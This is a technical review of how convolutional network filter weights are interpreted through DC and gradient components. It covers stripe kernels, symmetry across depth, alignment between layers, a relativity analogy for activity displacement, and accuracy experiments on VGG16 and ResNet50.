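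The remaining 15% also matter, as does the quality of the fit within each group. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are rather messy compared with those of other networks, perhaps because it predates training methods that carry a strong learning signal back to the early layers. Dynamically Typed also repeats a caution from Olah and collaborators that the taxonomy might help people and still be "ultimately somewhat arbitrary". A useful test would be to calculate the four energy shares for all 64 filters and see how often they predict the label a person gave.

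Researchers have since questioned whether single units in InceptionV1 are the right things to label. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a larger set. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. The default is twice as many features as units for the first layer and eight times as many for some later layers. The researchers chose these settings, so the ratios don't show how many features the first layer has. But if superposition occurs there, a correct reading of one filter could still miss a feature that the next layer assembles from several filters.

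### Stripes and larger kernels

VGG16's first layer uses 3×3 kernels, which are too small to fit more than a stripe or two. The first layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-34 and ResNet50 use 7×7 kernels, which the gradient reading describes less well. Frija-Altarac and Toews acknowledge that higher-order components matter more in larger filters.

A Gabor filter has an orientation, a stripe spacing, a position for the stripes and a width over which they fade. A gradient has only a direction and a strength. To see how much this loses, take a 7×7 kernel of vertical stripes with equal rows and no fading, where the weights cross zero at the centre and rise to the right there. The gradient's share of the energy depends sharply on the spacing, measured from one positive stripe to the next:

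| Spacing in pixels | Gradient share |
|---|---|
| 14 | 100% |
| 7 | 76% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 4 | 8% |

At a spacing of 14, the grid holds half a cycle, which is the gradient pattern itself. At 7, the gradient is still a fair summary. At 5 and 4, it is close to useless, since the three low-order components together have a random baseline of 6% in a 7×7 kernel.

The last case is worse than its share suggests. Here is one row of that kernel, followed by the same stripes moved one pixel to the left or right:

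```
 zero at centre      1  0 -1  0  1  0 -1
 peak at centre      0 -1  0  1  0 -1  0
```

The weights in the first row form a kernel that detects fine stripes. A single sharp edge through the centre gives a response of zero in either direction, because the weights on each side cancel. The weights rise to the right through the centre, but the outermost weights slope the other way and count for more in the projection, so the gradient points left. An analyst who relied on the gradient would wrongly conclude that the kernel detects an edge that brightens to the left.

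The second row has no gradient. Its only low-order part is a slightly negative DC component with 4.8% of the energy, so it would be read as a faint dark blob. The two kernels detect the same stripes shifted by one pixel, but these components give a different and incorrect description of each.

Real Gabor filters fade towards the edges. If the stripes in the first row fade this way, as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, the gradient points in the right direction again but holds only 3% of the filter's energy.

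Stripes and gradients don't describe every 7×7 kernel. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) grouped more than a million kernels from networks whose filters each handle one channel. The main groups included spots with a contrasting surround, crosses, and first and second derivatives. Only the first derivatives resemble a gradient. The kernels came from later layers because the first layer learns Gabor-like filters, so these groups don't replace a first-layer classification. They do suggest that striped kernels aren't the only 7×7 kernels that a gradient describes poorly.

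Higher-order DCT coefficients capture much of the striped pattern. The DCT pattern D30 accounts for 88% of the energy of the first striped kernel, and D40 accounts for 75% of the second. Slanted stripes are harder to describe this way because each DCT pattern weights the two diagonals equally, so representing a slant in one direction takes a combination of several patterns. For slanted stripes, fitting a Gabor function directly is simpler and gives both the spacing and the angle.

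These problems don't affect the colour half of the reading. Splitting three coefficients into a mean and a remainder works for any pattern, including D30, and for whole kernels. Averaging the red, green and blue kernels weight by weight gives a brightness kernel, and subtracting it from each of the three leaves the colour. An analyst can therefore measure how much of a 7×7 filter's energy concerns colour even when its gradient angle is meaningless.

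## What the components mean in deeper layers

After the first layer, the input channels are the outputs of earlier units instead of red, green and blue, so a coefficient gives little information about the image until someone works out what those units respond to.

### Three fixed filters and a learned mixture

Take a layer with C input channels and keep only the low-order components. The kernel for channel j is then

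Kⱼ = aⱼD00 + gⱼD10 + hⱼD01

Convolution is linear, so convolving a channel with this sum is the same as convolving it with each pattern separately and adding the results. If xⱼ is the activity in channel j and ∗ stands for convolution, a unit's output before the bias and ReLU is

Σⱼ Kⱼ ∗ xⱼ = Σⱼ [aⱼ(D00 ∗ xⱼ) + gⱼ(D10 ∗ xⱼ) + hⱼ(D01 ∗ xⱼ)]

The terms in round brackets are three fixed spatial filters, with no learned weights, applied to every channel. This produces 3C maps, which are the same for every unit in the layer. Each unit multiplies these maps by its learned weights a, g and h and sums the results at each position, which is a 1×1 convolution. The units therefore differ only in these weights and their biases. For a late VGG16 filter, the weights are the 1,536 low-order coefficients.

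Researchers have implemented both sides of the equation. Frija-Altarac and Toews build each kernel from its coefficients, then convolve. Ulicny and colleagues apply the fixed patterns first, creating a new map for each channel and frequency, and then learn how to combine the maps. *Harmonic Networks with Limited Training Samples* (2019) notes that storing all those maps takes extra memory and that merging the two steps gives equivalent results.

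The equation also holds with all nine patterns and 9C maps, so every ordinary 3×3 layer can be written this way. Frozen random filters followed by learned mixing have the same form. Using only three patterns limits the mixture to kernels whose weights form a level or sloping plane. The central weight of such a kernel always equals the average of all nine, so no single kernel of this kind can pick out a feature that is present at the centre and absent around it. Trained networks don't have this restriction, so how well the three filters describe them depends on how much of each kernel the DC and gradient components make up.

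### A gradient over a fur channel

Suppose that one channel in a middle layer responds to fur and another to brightness. Two units in the next layer, F and B, have no bias, and each uses a single left-right gradient kernel with 1, 0, −1 in every row. Unit F applies it to the fur channel and unit B to the brightness channel. The table shows each channel's activity from left to right, which is the same in all three rows, and each unit's output.

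| Scene | Fur | Brightness | Unit F | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cat on the left, equally bright carpet on the right | 8, 8, 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 24 | 0 |
| Cat's side, lit on the left and shaded on the right | 8, 8, 8 | 9, 9, 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Carpet on the left, grey cat on the right | 0, 8, 8 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two kernels are identical, so they have the same energy, gradient share and angle. But unit F responds to the side of a furry animal and ignores a strong shadow, while unit B responds to the shadow and ignores the animal. A gradient over a hidden channel means there is more of that channel's feature on one side than on the other. This is an edge in the ordinary sense only if the feature is brightness or closely tracks it.

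The DC component changes meaning in the same way. Over the fur channel, it measures how much fur is under the kernel, regardless of position.

Position also becomes less precise with depth. In VGG16's last group of layers, neighbouring positions are 16 image pixels apart, and each input value depends on a patch of at least 100 by 100 pixels. A left-right gradient there compares two large, overlapping regions of the photograph. It can indicate that fur is more common towards the left, but not where the cat's outline is to within a few pixels.

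The theory behind the three components doesn't address this problem. Shukla and Toews present their framework for scalar images, which have one number per pixel, so the question of what a channel represents doesn't arise.

### High-low frequency detectors

Filters with simple spatial weights can still be described clearly when someone has identified what the channels represent. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1. Each responds to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurred content on the other. In photographs, this pattern often occurs where a sharp object, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, meets an out-of-focus background. It can also occur within one object, for example where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen.

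The researchers established this description from the units' responses before examining the weights. They optimised synthetic images to activate each unit, collected the training images that activated it most, and measured tuning curves using artificial patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

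The weights were simple. For one unit, most of the strong input channels had positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, or the reverse. The same two groups of channels reappeared across the family, arranged at different angles. To check the grouping, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large set of weights by a few groups of channels, each with its own spatial pattern. It recovered one group for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. When the researchers tested these groups on plain textures, the responses depended on frequency but little on orientation.

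In DCT terms, this looks like two opposing gradients. It has the same structure as the first-layer filter with a reversed blue kernel, except that "high frequency" and "low frequency" replace yellow and blue. Schubert and colleagues say columns of the weights have a 1-2-1 pattern like the Sobel kernel, which is mostly gradient. They didn't calculate DCT energy shares, so the resemblance is qualitative.

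Spatial frequency in the image is different from spatial frequency in a filter's weights. The unit detects a boundary of high-frequency texture using low-order weights, which it can do because earlier units have already detected the texture. Deleting higher-order components from this layer would therefore not necessarily remove its sensitivity to fine detail.

Besides InceptionV1, similar units appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. But the analysis is approximate. In InceptionV1, a 1×1 layer sits between the two layers studied, so the weights analyzed are products of two sets of weights, and the calculation leaves out any nonlinear steps in the connections.

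### Why hidden weights need context

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program. Someone reverse-engineering the program has to name the values it stores before the instructions make sense. The paper suggests naming each unit in a network with a synthetic image that strongly activates it, and displaying these images next to the weights that connect the units.

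One of their examples is a unit that detects cars. They combine the input channels at each position of its filter and produce an image for each combination. The images show windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. An up-down gradient on the window channels and the opposite gradient on the wheel channels would describe much the same arrangement. But the gradients alone would show only that some channels matter more at the top and others at the bottom.

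These names can be wrong or incomplete. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If the fur channel also responded to printed text, unit F could respond just as strongly to a newspaper on a plain table. Its kernel would be unchanged and its gradient angle still correct, but "side of a furry animal" would be a poor description.

Multiplying the weights of successive layers can describe a filter in terms of an earlier, better understood layer, without naming the channels in between. Voss and colleagues often do this, but they also show how it can fail. Many boundary detectors in InceptionV1 respond to high-frequency texture on either side of a boundary, and they receive input from both types of high-low frequency detector. When the weights are multiplied without the ReLU between them, the contributions of the two types cancel, and the boundary detector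 appears to have no connection to high-frequency texture. In the real network, ReLU removes the negative response of one type before it can cancel the positive response of the other.

Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights and acknowledge that they don't know how much the many small ones matter.

### Symmetry and frequency by depth

In the thesis, Frija-Altarac sorts 3×3 kernels from ImageNet-trained VGG16 and ResNet50 by β², using the averaging definition of symmetry. Antisymmetric kernels dominate the early layers, and symmetric ones the deeper layers.

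The dominance of symmetric kernels in deeper layers is more surprising, because random kernels are far more often antisymmetric than symmetric under this definition. A low β² doesn't guarantee a large DC share, but if these kernels are also mostly DC, deeper units depend more on whether features are present nearby and less on which side they are on.

The analysis covers only the largest 10% of filters in each layer and, within them, the largest 10% of kernels, or about 1% of the kernels in a wide layer. Frija-Altarac assumes that most filters have little effect on the network and that a filter's norm, the square root of its energy, measures its importance well enough. This assumption is common in work on shrinking networks, but a filter's norm can change without changing what the network computes. Multiplying one VGG16 filter and its bias by 10, then dividing by 10 every kernel in the next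 layer that receives its output, moves the filter up the ranking but leaves the network's output the same, because ReLU and pooling preserve the factor of 10. Frija-Altarac also describes the energy shares of all kernels as similar throughout both networks, so the trend in symmetry may be stronger among the largest kernels than among the rest.

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, find a related trend without selecting kernels by size. They average all the kernels in a layer and measure how much the average changes when rotated or reflected. In VGG networks, the average kernel tends to become more symmetric with depth, and an untrained VGG16 doesn't show this symmetry. This is weaker evidence about individual kernels than it seems, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a layer could have an almost perfectly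 symmetric average even if every kernel in it were a strong gradient.

Their results also show that a gradient may be unrelated to image content. In ResNet-18, the symmetry drops sharply at some layers that move the filter two positions at a time. In these layers, the filter covers the zero padding on the top and left of the input but not on the bottom and right, and training adapts the weights to this imbalance. The asymmetry disappears when the padding is applied evenly. An analyst who finds a consistent gradient in such a layer should therefore check the padding before giving the gradient a visual meaning. The task also affects symmetry. A VGG16 trained to count heads did not develop highly symmetric average kernels, whereas one trained to read house numbers did in most layers.

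*Understanding convolutional neural networks through Z-transform* (Togawa and Jin'no, 2025) uses spatial frequency to study depth. The Z-transform of a kernel shows how strongly the kernel amplifies each spatial frequency. For a single row, the flat pattern (1, 1, 1) responds most to a constant input. The gradient (1, 0, −1) blocks a constant input and responds most to a wave that repeats every four positions. The pattern (1, −2, 1) responds most to a wave that repeats every two positions. The DC component is therefore low-frequency and the gradient is mid-frequency, even though both are low-order in the DCT.

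They applied the method to their own networks and to pretrained InceptionV3, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Early layers capture high frequencies, and deeper layers respond increasingly to low ones. This fits the shift from antisymmetric to symmetric kernels, because the weights of an antisymmetric kernel, under either definition, sum to zero, so the kernel blocks a constant input. They also removed kernels and found that those with large weights and low-frequency responses were critical to performance.

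These frequencies describe variation across a layer's input, which is an image only in the first layer. In VGG16's last group of layers, a wave that repeats every four positions repeats every 64 pixels in the photograph, and what varies might be the response to fur. Low frequency in a deep layer therefore means that a unit responds to a feature spread over a wide area, and that feature could itself be a fine texture.

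### Alignment within a filter

Frija-Altarac also examines the direction of the gradients in each filter, using the same kind of plot as for the first layer but without the height. In many deeper filters, the points lie roughly along a line through the centre. The gradients of some kernels point one way and those of others the opposite way, with few at right angles. Frija-Altarac calls this a bipolar orientation.

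This makes a filter much easier to describe. If all the gradients lie along one axis, each kernel has the same direction u and a signed strength sⱼ. The gradient part of the response is then

Σⱼ sⱼ (gradient of xⱼ along u) = gradient along u of Σⱼ sⱼxⱼ

The unit combines its channels into one map, adding those with positive strengths and subtracting those with negative ones, then takes a single gradient of that map. With 512 channels, this reduces 1,024 gradient coefficients to 512 signed strengths and one angle. The unit measures a contrast between two groups of features, one on each side. High-low frequency detectors have this form, and so would a unit that responded to fur on the left and grass on the right.

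The evidence for alignment is mainly visual and comes from the five or ten strongest filters in each layer. Alignment would be easy to measure as the share of a filter's gradient energy that lies along its best axis. This share is 100% for perfect alignment and about 53% for 512 random kernels. For three random kernels it is about 83%, because a line can fit a few points well by chance. Alignment is therefore much more informative in a deep filter than in a first-layer filter with only three kernels.

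Frija-Altarac finds the axis from the covariance of the points, which subtracts their average position. This works well when the two opposite groups balance, but badly for a filter whose kernels all point the same way with equal strength, because subtracting the average leaves no spread to measure. Measuring the spread around the centre of the plane would handle both cases.

### Alignment between layers

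In the thesis, Frija-Altarac next tests whether orientations match across layers. Each filter in one layer produces a channel, and every filter in the next layer has a kernel that receives it. Frija-Altarac compares each filter's main orientation with the gradient angles of the kernels that receive its channel, giving more weight to kernels with strong antisymmetric parts. In an untrained VGG16, the differences are spread evenly over all angles. After training, they cluster around 0° and 180° in each of the twelve pairs of adjacent layers.

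Suppose a unit detects vertical edges with a left-right gradient. A receiving kernel with the same orientation compares the amount of vertical edge on the left and right. A kernel at right angles compares the amount above and below, which could help detect where an edge ends. The clustering means the comparison across the edge is more common or stronger. Ignoring ReLU, applying the row (1, 0, −1) twice gives (1, 0, −2, 0, 1), which responds to a stripe, so two low-order layers can combine into a pattern that neither contains.

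This alignment is probably real structure. It is absent before training and appears at every depth, and its peaks at both 0° and 180° are what bipolar filters should produce. Frija-Altarac also shows that two successive gradients weaken a signal more when they are at right angles than when they point in the same direction, so aligned weights may be useful because they preserve more of the signal.

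But the histograms don't show that training matched particular kernels to particular channels. If most filters in two adjacent layers favoured the same axis, the differences would cluster around 0° and 180° even if the connections between them were random. Comparison with an untrained network can't rule this out, because untrained filters share no preferred axis. A better control would keep the trained orientations and shuffle which channel each kernel receives. Any peaks that remained would reflect an axis preferred across the whole layer, and the amount they shrank would measure how specific the connections are.

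The result also comes from VGG16 alone. Its 3×3 layers follow one another directly, apart from pooling steps, so each filter can be matched to the kernels that receive its output. ResNet50 has 1×1 layers and skip connections that break this correspondence. According to the thesis, its analysis of trained networks covers only the largest 10% of filters per layer, but its description of this test refers to all filters.

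### Horizontal bands in the last layers

A shared axis is easiest to see in the final layers. Frija-Altarac observes that the filters there in VGG16 and ResNet50 converge on a vertical gradient direction. Their weights change from top to bottom and stay similar from left to right, so they look like horizontal stripes.

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, had already described these stripes in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. When they trained a simplified network on ImageNet photographs rotated by 90 degrees, the horizontal bands became vertical. The same happened when they retrained the three standard networks. The bands therefore come from the photographs, in which up and down differ in ways that left and right do not.

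The bands also depend on the architecture. Many networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions and so discards where a feature was. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the bands preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise remove. When they removed the pooling, the bands disappeared from InceptionV1, ResNet50 and the simplified network. They remained in VGG19, so pooling can't be the whole explanation, particularly for the closely related VGG16. When the simplified network averaged only along each row, which keeps vertical position, the bands disappeared from the last layer but appeared clearly in the one before it.

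The gradient component captures only some of these bands. A kernel with positive weights at the top and negative weights at the bottom is an up-down gradient. A kernel with a positive middle row between two negative ones is D02, which is higher-order and has no gradient component. Measuring the gradient and D02 coefficients would show how much of the banding a low-order description misses.

Banding is one of the best-explained spatial patterns in these networks, since changing the training images changes it predictably. But it does little to distinguish units, because nearly every unit in the layer has it. The same up-down gradient might help one unit detect windows above wheels and another detect sky above grass.

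### What orientation leaves unnamed

Alignment has the same limitation when it varies between filters. Suppose the unit that responds to fur on the left and grass on the right has a third input channel, for brickwork, whose kernel is all zeros. Exchanging the fur and brickwork kernels would make the unit respond to brick on the left and grass on the right, but the filter's energy shares, β² values and main axis would stay the same. The angle between layers would also stay the same if the filters that produce the fur and brickwork channels had the same orientation.

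Orientation therefore gives the spatial arrangement, and the mixing weights show which channels take part, but an analyst has to study the channels to name what they detect. This was manageable for high-low frequency detectors because two groups of channels accounted for most of their strong weights. If a few groups are enough for most deep filters, an analyst could name the groups and describe each unit with a short list of contrasts. If most filters need dozens of groups, the full description will be too long to use, even though the spatial part remains simple. An analyst could test this by applying NMF to every filter in a layer and counting the groups needed to reproduce each filter's weights to a fixed accuracy.

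## How the components move activity across the image

Frija-Altarac and Toews interpret the DC and gradient components by their effect on activity over several layers, in a theory called elementary information mechanics. They start with a spot of activity in one layer and track where it moves as later kernels process it.

### A single row of pixels

Frija-Altarac and Toews begin with a row that contains one active pixel, called an impulse, and two kernels that are two pixels wide. The sum kernel [1, 1] corresponds to the DC component and the difference kernel [−1, 1] to a gradient. Mathematical convolution places a copy of the kernel wherever a pixel is active:

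```
 input                    0  1  0
 after [1, 1]           0  1  1  0
 after [-1, 1]          0 -1  1  0
 after [-1, 1] + ReLU   0  0  1  0
```

A two-pixel kernel has no middle pixel, so its outputs fall halfway between the input positions. Given a single active pixel, the sum kernel puts equal activity half a pixel to each side, so the centre of the activity doesn't move. The difference kernel [−1, 1] puts −1 on the left and 1 on the right. ReLU then sets the −1 to zero, which leaves one active pixel half a pixel to the right of the original. The kernel [1, −1] moves activity to the left instead. These directions reverse in software that doesn't rotate the kernel by 180 degrees, so there a kernel whose weights rise to the right moves activity to the left.

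Repeating these steps produces three kinds of motion. Diffusion comes from applying the sum kernel repeatedly, which turns the row into 1 1, then 1 2 1, then 1 3 3 1, a widening bell shape around the starting point. Translation comes from repeating one difference kernel with ReLU, which moves the impulse half a pixel in the same direction each time. Vibration comes from alternating [−1, 1] and [1, −1], which moves the impulse right, then left, with no net movement.

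Translation and vibration both depend on ReLU. *DC is all you need* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) shows that ReLU adds a constant, or DC, term to a signal. For example, a sine wave of amplitude 1 averages zero before ReLU and 1/π (about 0.32) after it. This DC term is part of the activity, not the kernel. The difference kernel's output also sums to zero before ReLU, so it has no well-defined centre. After ReLU the sum is positive, so the activity has a centre that the next kernel can move.

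An impulse is a special case, however. If three neighbouring pixels are active, the difference kernel gives −1 at the left edge, 1 at the right edge and 0 in between, and ReLU keeps only the right edge. The centre of the activity shifts by 1.5 pixels, three times the maximum distance this kernel can move anything, because the rest of the pattern has disappeared. A rectified gradient is still an edge detector, and it appears to move an impulse because the edge of a one-pixel spot is right next to the spot's centre.

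### Ten steps with a 3×3 kernel

Frija-Altarac and Toews mix the DC component with a rightward gradient in 3×3 kernels. The mixing ratio β² is the gradient's share of the energy. They apply the same kernel ten times to a single active pixel and record the centre of mass, which is the average horizontal position weighted by activity. The last column gives the distance predicted by their theory, which is explained below.

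| β² | With ReLU (pixels) | Without ReLU (pixels) | Predicted (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.71 | 4.71 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 7.72 | 7.45 | 7.07 |
| 0.75 | 8.86 | 4.69 | 8.66 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With ReLU, more gradient always means more movement, up to one pixel per step, which is as far as a 3×3 kernel reaches. Without ReLU, the displacement rises and then falls back to zero as the gradient component grows. The fall depends partly on the displacement formula, which weights each position by the absolute value of its activity, so a pure gradient's negative copy on the left balances its positive copy on the right. If negative activity kept its sign, the displacement would be 14.1 pixels for β² = 0.75, further than ten 3×3 kernels can reach, and undefined for β² = 1.

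They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative activity positive instead of deleting it. The displacements for the four non-zero ratios were then 4.71, 7.65, 8.53 and 0. Deleting negative activity is therefore essential for a pure gradient, but it makes little difference when the kernel is at least a quarter DC.

A larger test pattern, a filled circle with a radius of 19 pixels, shows the limits of using the centre of mass to measure movement. With a pure gradient, the centre of mass jumps 18.8 pixels in the first step because ReLU deletes everything except the circle's right edge. When the gradient alternates between right and left, the edge vibrates, but after 100 steps the activity is still centred 17 pixels to the right of its starting point, because reversing the direction does not restore what ReLU deleted. At β² = 0.75, the centre of mass moves 102 pixels in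 100 steps, slightly more than the supposed maximum.

### Deriving the displacement

The results for small β² follow from a short calculation. Mixing the unit-length DC pattern with a unit-length rightward gradient gives these weights in each row:

left = √(1 − β²)/3 − β/√6  
middle = √(1 − β²)/3  
right = √(1 − β²)/3 + β/√6

The left weight is zero or positive as long as β² is at most 0.4. Activity after ReLU is never negative either, so up to this limit every product is non-negative and ReLU has nothing to remove. Each step then moves the centre of mass by the kernel's own centre of mass, whatever the pattern:

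displacement per step = (right − left)/(left + middle + right) = 0.816 × β/√(1 − β²)

The constant 0.816 is 2/√6. At β² = 0.25 the formula gives 0.471 pixels per step, or 4.71 in ten steps, exactly as in the simulation. This also explains why the results with and without ReLU are identical there.

When β² is above 0.4, the left weight is negative and ReLU removes activity at the trailing edge. The speed then depends on the pattern as well as the kernel. At β² = 0.5, a single pixel moves 0.69 pixels in the first step and averages 0.77 pixels per step over ten steps. The circle averages 0.81 over 100 steps because most of its area is too far from the trailing edge for ReLU to affect it.

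### The comparison with special relativity

In special relativity, a particle's total energy E, momentum p and mass m satisfy

E² = (mc²)² + (pc)²

where c is the speed of light. The particle's speed as a fraction of c is conventionally written β, and it equals pc/E. Frija-Altarac and Toews match E to a kernel's overall size (the square root of its energy), pc to the size of its antisymmetric part and mc² to the size of its symmetric part. The counterpart of c is the furthest that activity can move in one layer. They substitute their mixing ratio into the relativistic formulas and conclude that activity moves at a fraction β of the maximum speed. For a 3×3 kernel, that means β pixels per step.

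The algebra is correct, but it cannot show that activity moves at speed β. The two parts of a kernel are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up by Pythagoras' theorem. Calling one part momentum and the other rest energy is then enough to reproduce the energy equation. The match follows from these definitions, which don't refer to the position of any activity. Testing the speed requires a separate calculation or a simulation.

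The derived displacement does not quite match the predicted speed, β. For β² up to 0.4, it is proportional to β/√(1 − β²). In relativity, β is a particle's speed and this expression is the ratio of its momentum to its rest energy, pc/mc², which grows without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light. For 3×3 kernels the two curves happen to stay close. Activity moves about 18% slower than predicted when β is very small, at exactly the predicted speed when β² = 1/3, and 9% faster when β² = 0.5. ReLU bends the curve so that it meets the prediction again at β² = 1.

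The theory fits other kernel sizes less closely. Adding [1, 1] and [−1, 1] gives [0, 2], which has β² = 0.5. This kernel moves every pattern at the maximum speed for its width, while the theory predicts 71% of that speed. A 5×5 gradient moves activity more slowly than predicted. Some of its positive weights lie in an inner column, so its first step moves an impulse 1.62 pixels instead of the maximum of 2. Frija-Altarac and Toews report that both sizes depart from the prediction.

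Even among 3×3 kernels, β² does not determine how fast activity moves. A kernel with a single 1 to the right of its centre has β² = 0.75 under the averaging definition, but it moves activity by one pixel per step instead of the predicted 0.87. The saddle has β² = 1 under the same definition, but Frija-Altarac notes that it causes no displacement, because its positive weights sit in opposite corners. The sign of the DC component matters too. A flat kernel has β² = 0 whether its weights are positive or negative, but if they are negative and there is no bias, ReLU sets its entire output to zero instead of letting it diffuse.

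Frija-Altarac's thesis also presents a theorem that symmetric kernels never move the centre of mass, even after ReLU. The proof adds up the effects of separate pixels, which is not valid once ReLU has acted on their sum. For example, a Laplacian with 4 at the centre and −1 in the four adjacent positions changes two neighbouring pixels with activity 3 and 1 to 11 and 1. Every other position is zero or negative, so ReLU leaves it at zero. The centre of mass moves from 0.25 to 0.08 pixels from the stronger pixel. The theorem does hold for symmetric kernels without negative weights, including a positive DC component.

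The relativistic formula is therefore a good approximation for one family of kernels, the 3×3 mixtures of positive DC and a gradient. For that family, the exact formula involves no physics and is just as simple up to β² = 0.4.

### What Shukla and Toews add

Shukla and Toews repeat the displacement tests and acknowledge that the results follow the relativistic curve "closely but not exactly". They also calculate that if every layer applies a two-pixel difference kernel that points left or right with equal probability, an impulse has a 25% chance of ending where it started after ten layers and a 0.2% chance of moving the same way every time. They associate ending where it started with vibration, although an impulse that moves five steps right and then five steps left would also end there.

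This model most naturally describes a network with random weights. Trained layers may behave differently, because the orientations in adjacent VGG16 layers tend to align. Shukla and Toews suggest estimating the proportion of left and right kernels from a trained network, which would bring the model closer to real weights. Their argument that gradients average out over many layers and leave only a smooth blur also depends on the directions varying at random rather than persisting across layers.

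They also compare the narrowing of a moving pattern with length contraction, the relativistic shortening of fast-moving objects. In the circle simulations at β² = 0.5, the circle's horizontal spread falls from 10.89 to 10.45 pixels between the first step and the hundredth. That is a reduction of about 4%, compared with 29% under relativity.

The rest of Shukla and Toews's paper relates repeated blurring to the equations for heat, quantum waves and the expansion of the universe, and runs a standard blob detector on images of molecules, brains, a simulated galaxy and the cosmic microwave background. They state that the analogies with quantum mechanics and cosmology are "not claims of physical identity". The blob detector uses a fixed Gaussian blur instead of learned kernels, so these demonstrations provide no evidence about what trained filters compute.

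### From one kernel to a trained layer

All the displacement simulations use one channel and repeatedly apply a single kernel, or a kernel and its mirror image. A trained layer adds the outputs of many kernels and applies ReLU once, to the total. Frija-Altarac argues that the analysis extends to multiple channels by superposition, meaning that the separate effects add up. This holds before ReLU but not after it. If one kernel contributes −1 at some position and another contributes 1, the unit outputs 0, whereas rectifying the two separately and then adding them would give 1.

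Constant input from other channels or the bias can remove the directional effect of a gradient kernel followed by ReLU. Suppose the kernel turns an impulse into −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and the other inputs add 2 at every position. The sums are 1 on the left and 3 on the right, both positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The impulse then produces a dip on the left and an equal bump on the right instead of moving. Whether gradients move activity in a trained network therefore depends on what else reaches the unit. Researchers could test this by adding a small spot of activity to one channel while the network processes a photograph, then measuring where the next layer's outputs change.

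If the effect holds, it might help explain why training enlarges a unit's effective receptive field, the part of the image that noticeably influences its output. Wenjie Luo and colleagues reported this enlargement in 2016 and found that in untrained networks the field grows only with the square root of depth. Diffusion also spreads with the square root of the number of steps. Ten 3×3 averaging steps spread an impulse to a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels, whereas ten aligned gradient steps can carry it 10 pixels. Frija-Altarac proposes that aligned gradients cause the enlargement but leaves testing this to future work.

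Displacement also matters when an analyst overlays a deep layer's activity on the photograph to see what caused it. In VGG16's last group of layers, where neighboring positions are 16 image pixels apart, three successive shifts of one position could put the activity 48 pixels from its source. The mechanics could help correct for such a shift, but it does not identify what caused the activity, because a kernel with β² = 0.25 moves a spot of activity by 0.47 positions whether the channel responds to fur or to brightness.

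## What accuracy experiments show and where they stop

The main argument for focusing on DC and gradient components is that networks restricted to them still classify images well. The experiments supporting this use either truncation or retraining. Truncation deletes components from trained kernels and changes nothing else, so the drop in accuracy measures how much those components contributed to the trained network's accuracy. Retraining allows only some components and lets the network adjust after the others are deleted, or learn from the start without them. It measures what a network can learn with restricted kernels, even if it solves the task differently from the original network. All the accuracies over 90% come from retraining.

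### Truncating trained networks on ImageNet

Frija-Altarac and Toews started with VGG16 and ResNet50 networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They split every 3×3 kernel into its nine components, kept only the lowest-order ones and measured accuracy. They then trained the truncated networks for eight epochs, or passes through the training images, at a low learning rate. With about 1.28 million training images and 256 images per update, each network received about 40,000 small updates.

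Accuracy fell sharply at truncation. Most of the recovery came in the first epoch, and with three components the two networks ended at 92% and 94% of their original accuracy. The paper gives the higher figure for ResNet50, while Frija-Altarac's thesis gives it for VGG16. One version presumably has the labels switched. The mistake matters for judging whether energy shares predict recovery. VGG16 has the larger low-order share, 79% against 62% for ResNet50, and it recovers better than ResNet50 in the thesis but worse in the paper.

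Reporting accuracy as a percentage of baseline also makes the loss look small. If the original network labels 70% of images correctly, a modified network with 92% of that accuracy labels 64.4% correctly. The error rate rises from 30% to 35.6%, which is nearly a fifth more mistakes.

The drop in accuracy at truncation, before retraining, suggests that the original networks relied on their higher-order components, even in VGG16, where these hold only 21% of the energy. Frija-Altarac's thesis concludes from the accuracy recovered after retraining that "higher frequency components have a minor effect". That is a fair description of the retrained networks, but not of the original ones.

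The drop could also exaggerate how much the deleted components mattered. Removing 21% of a kernel's energy reduces its norm to 89% of the original. If the output of every layer in VGG16 shrank in proportion, the signal after thirteen layers would have about 22% of its usual strength, while the biases stayed the same. The network might then fail because the biases are too large relative to the signal, even if the deleted patterns carried little information. It would help to test this by rescaling each truncated layer until its outputs are as strong as before, and by deleting different components with the same total energy to see whether accuracy falls as far.

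It is also unclear how much the networks changed as they recovered. Frija-Altarac and Toews say they retrained only the preserved components. If the final classifier did stay fixed, the last convolutional layer had to keep producing outputs it could use, which favours the view that many units kept their old function. The low learning rate also supports this view. But small changes in many layers can add up, and neither the paper nor the thesis reports how far the coefficients moved or whether individual units still responded to the same images.

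### Training from scratch with components missing

A second set of experiments has no trained filters to preserve. Frija-Altarac and Toews trained VGG16 from random weights on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and allowed each kernel only its lowest-order components. The thesis adds the reverse test, in which the kernels have only their highest-order components. Putting the two together allows a comparison at equal numbers:

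| Components allowed | Lowest-order only | Highest-order only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 30.6% |
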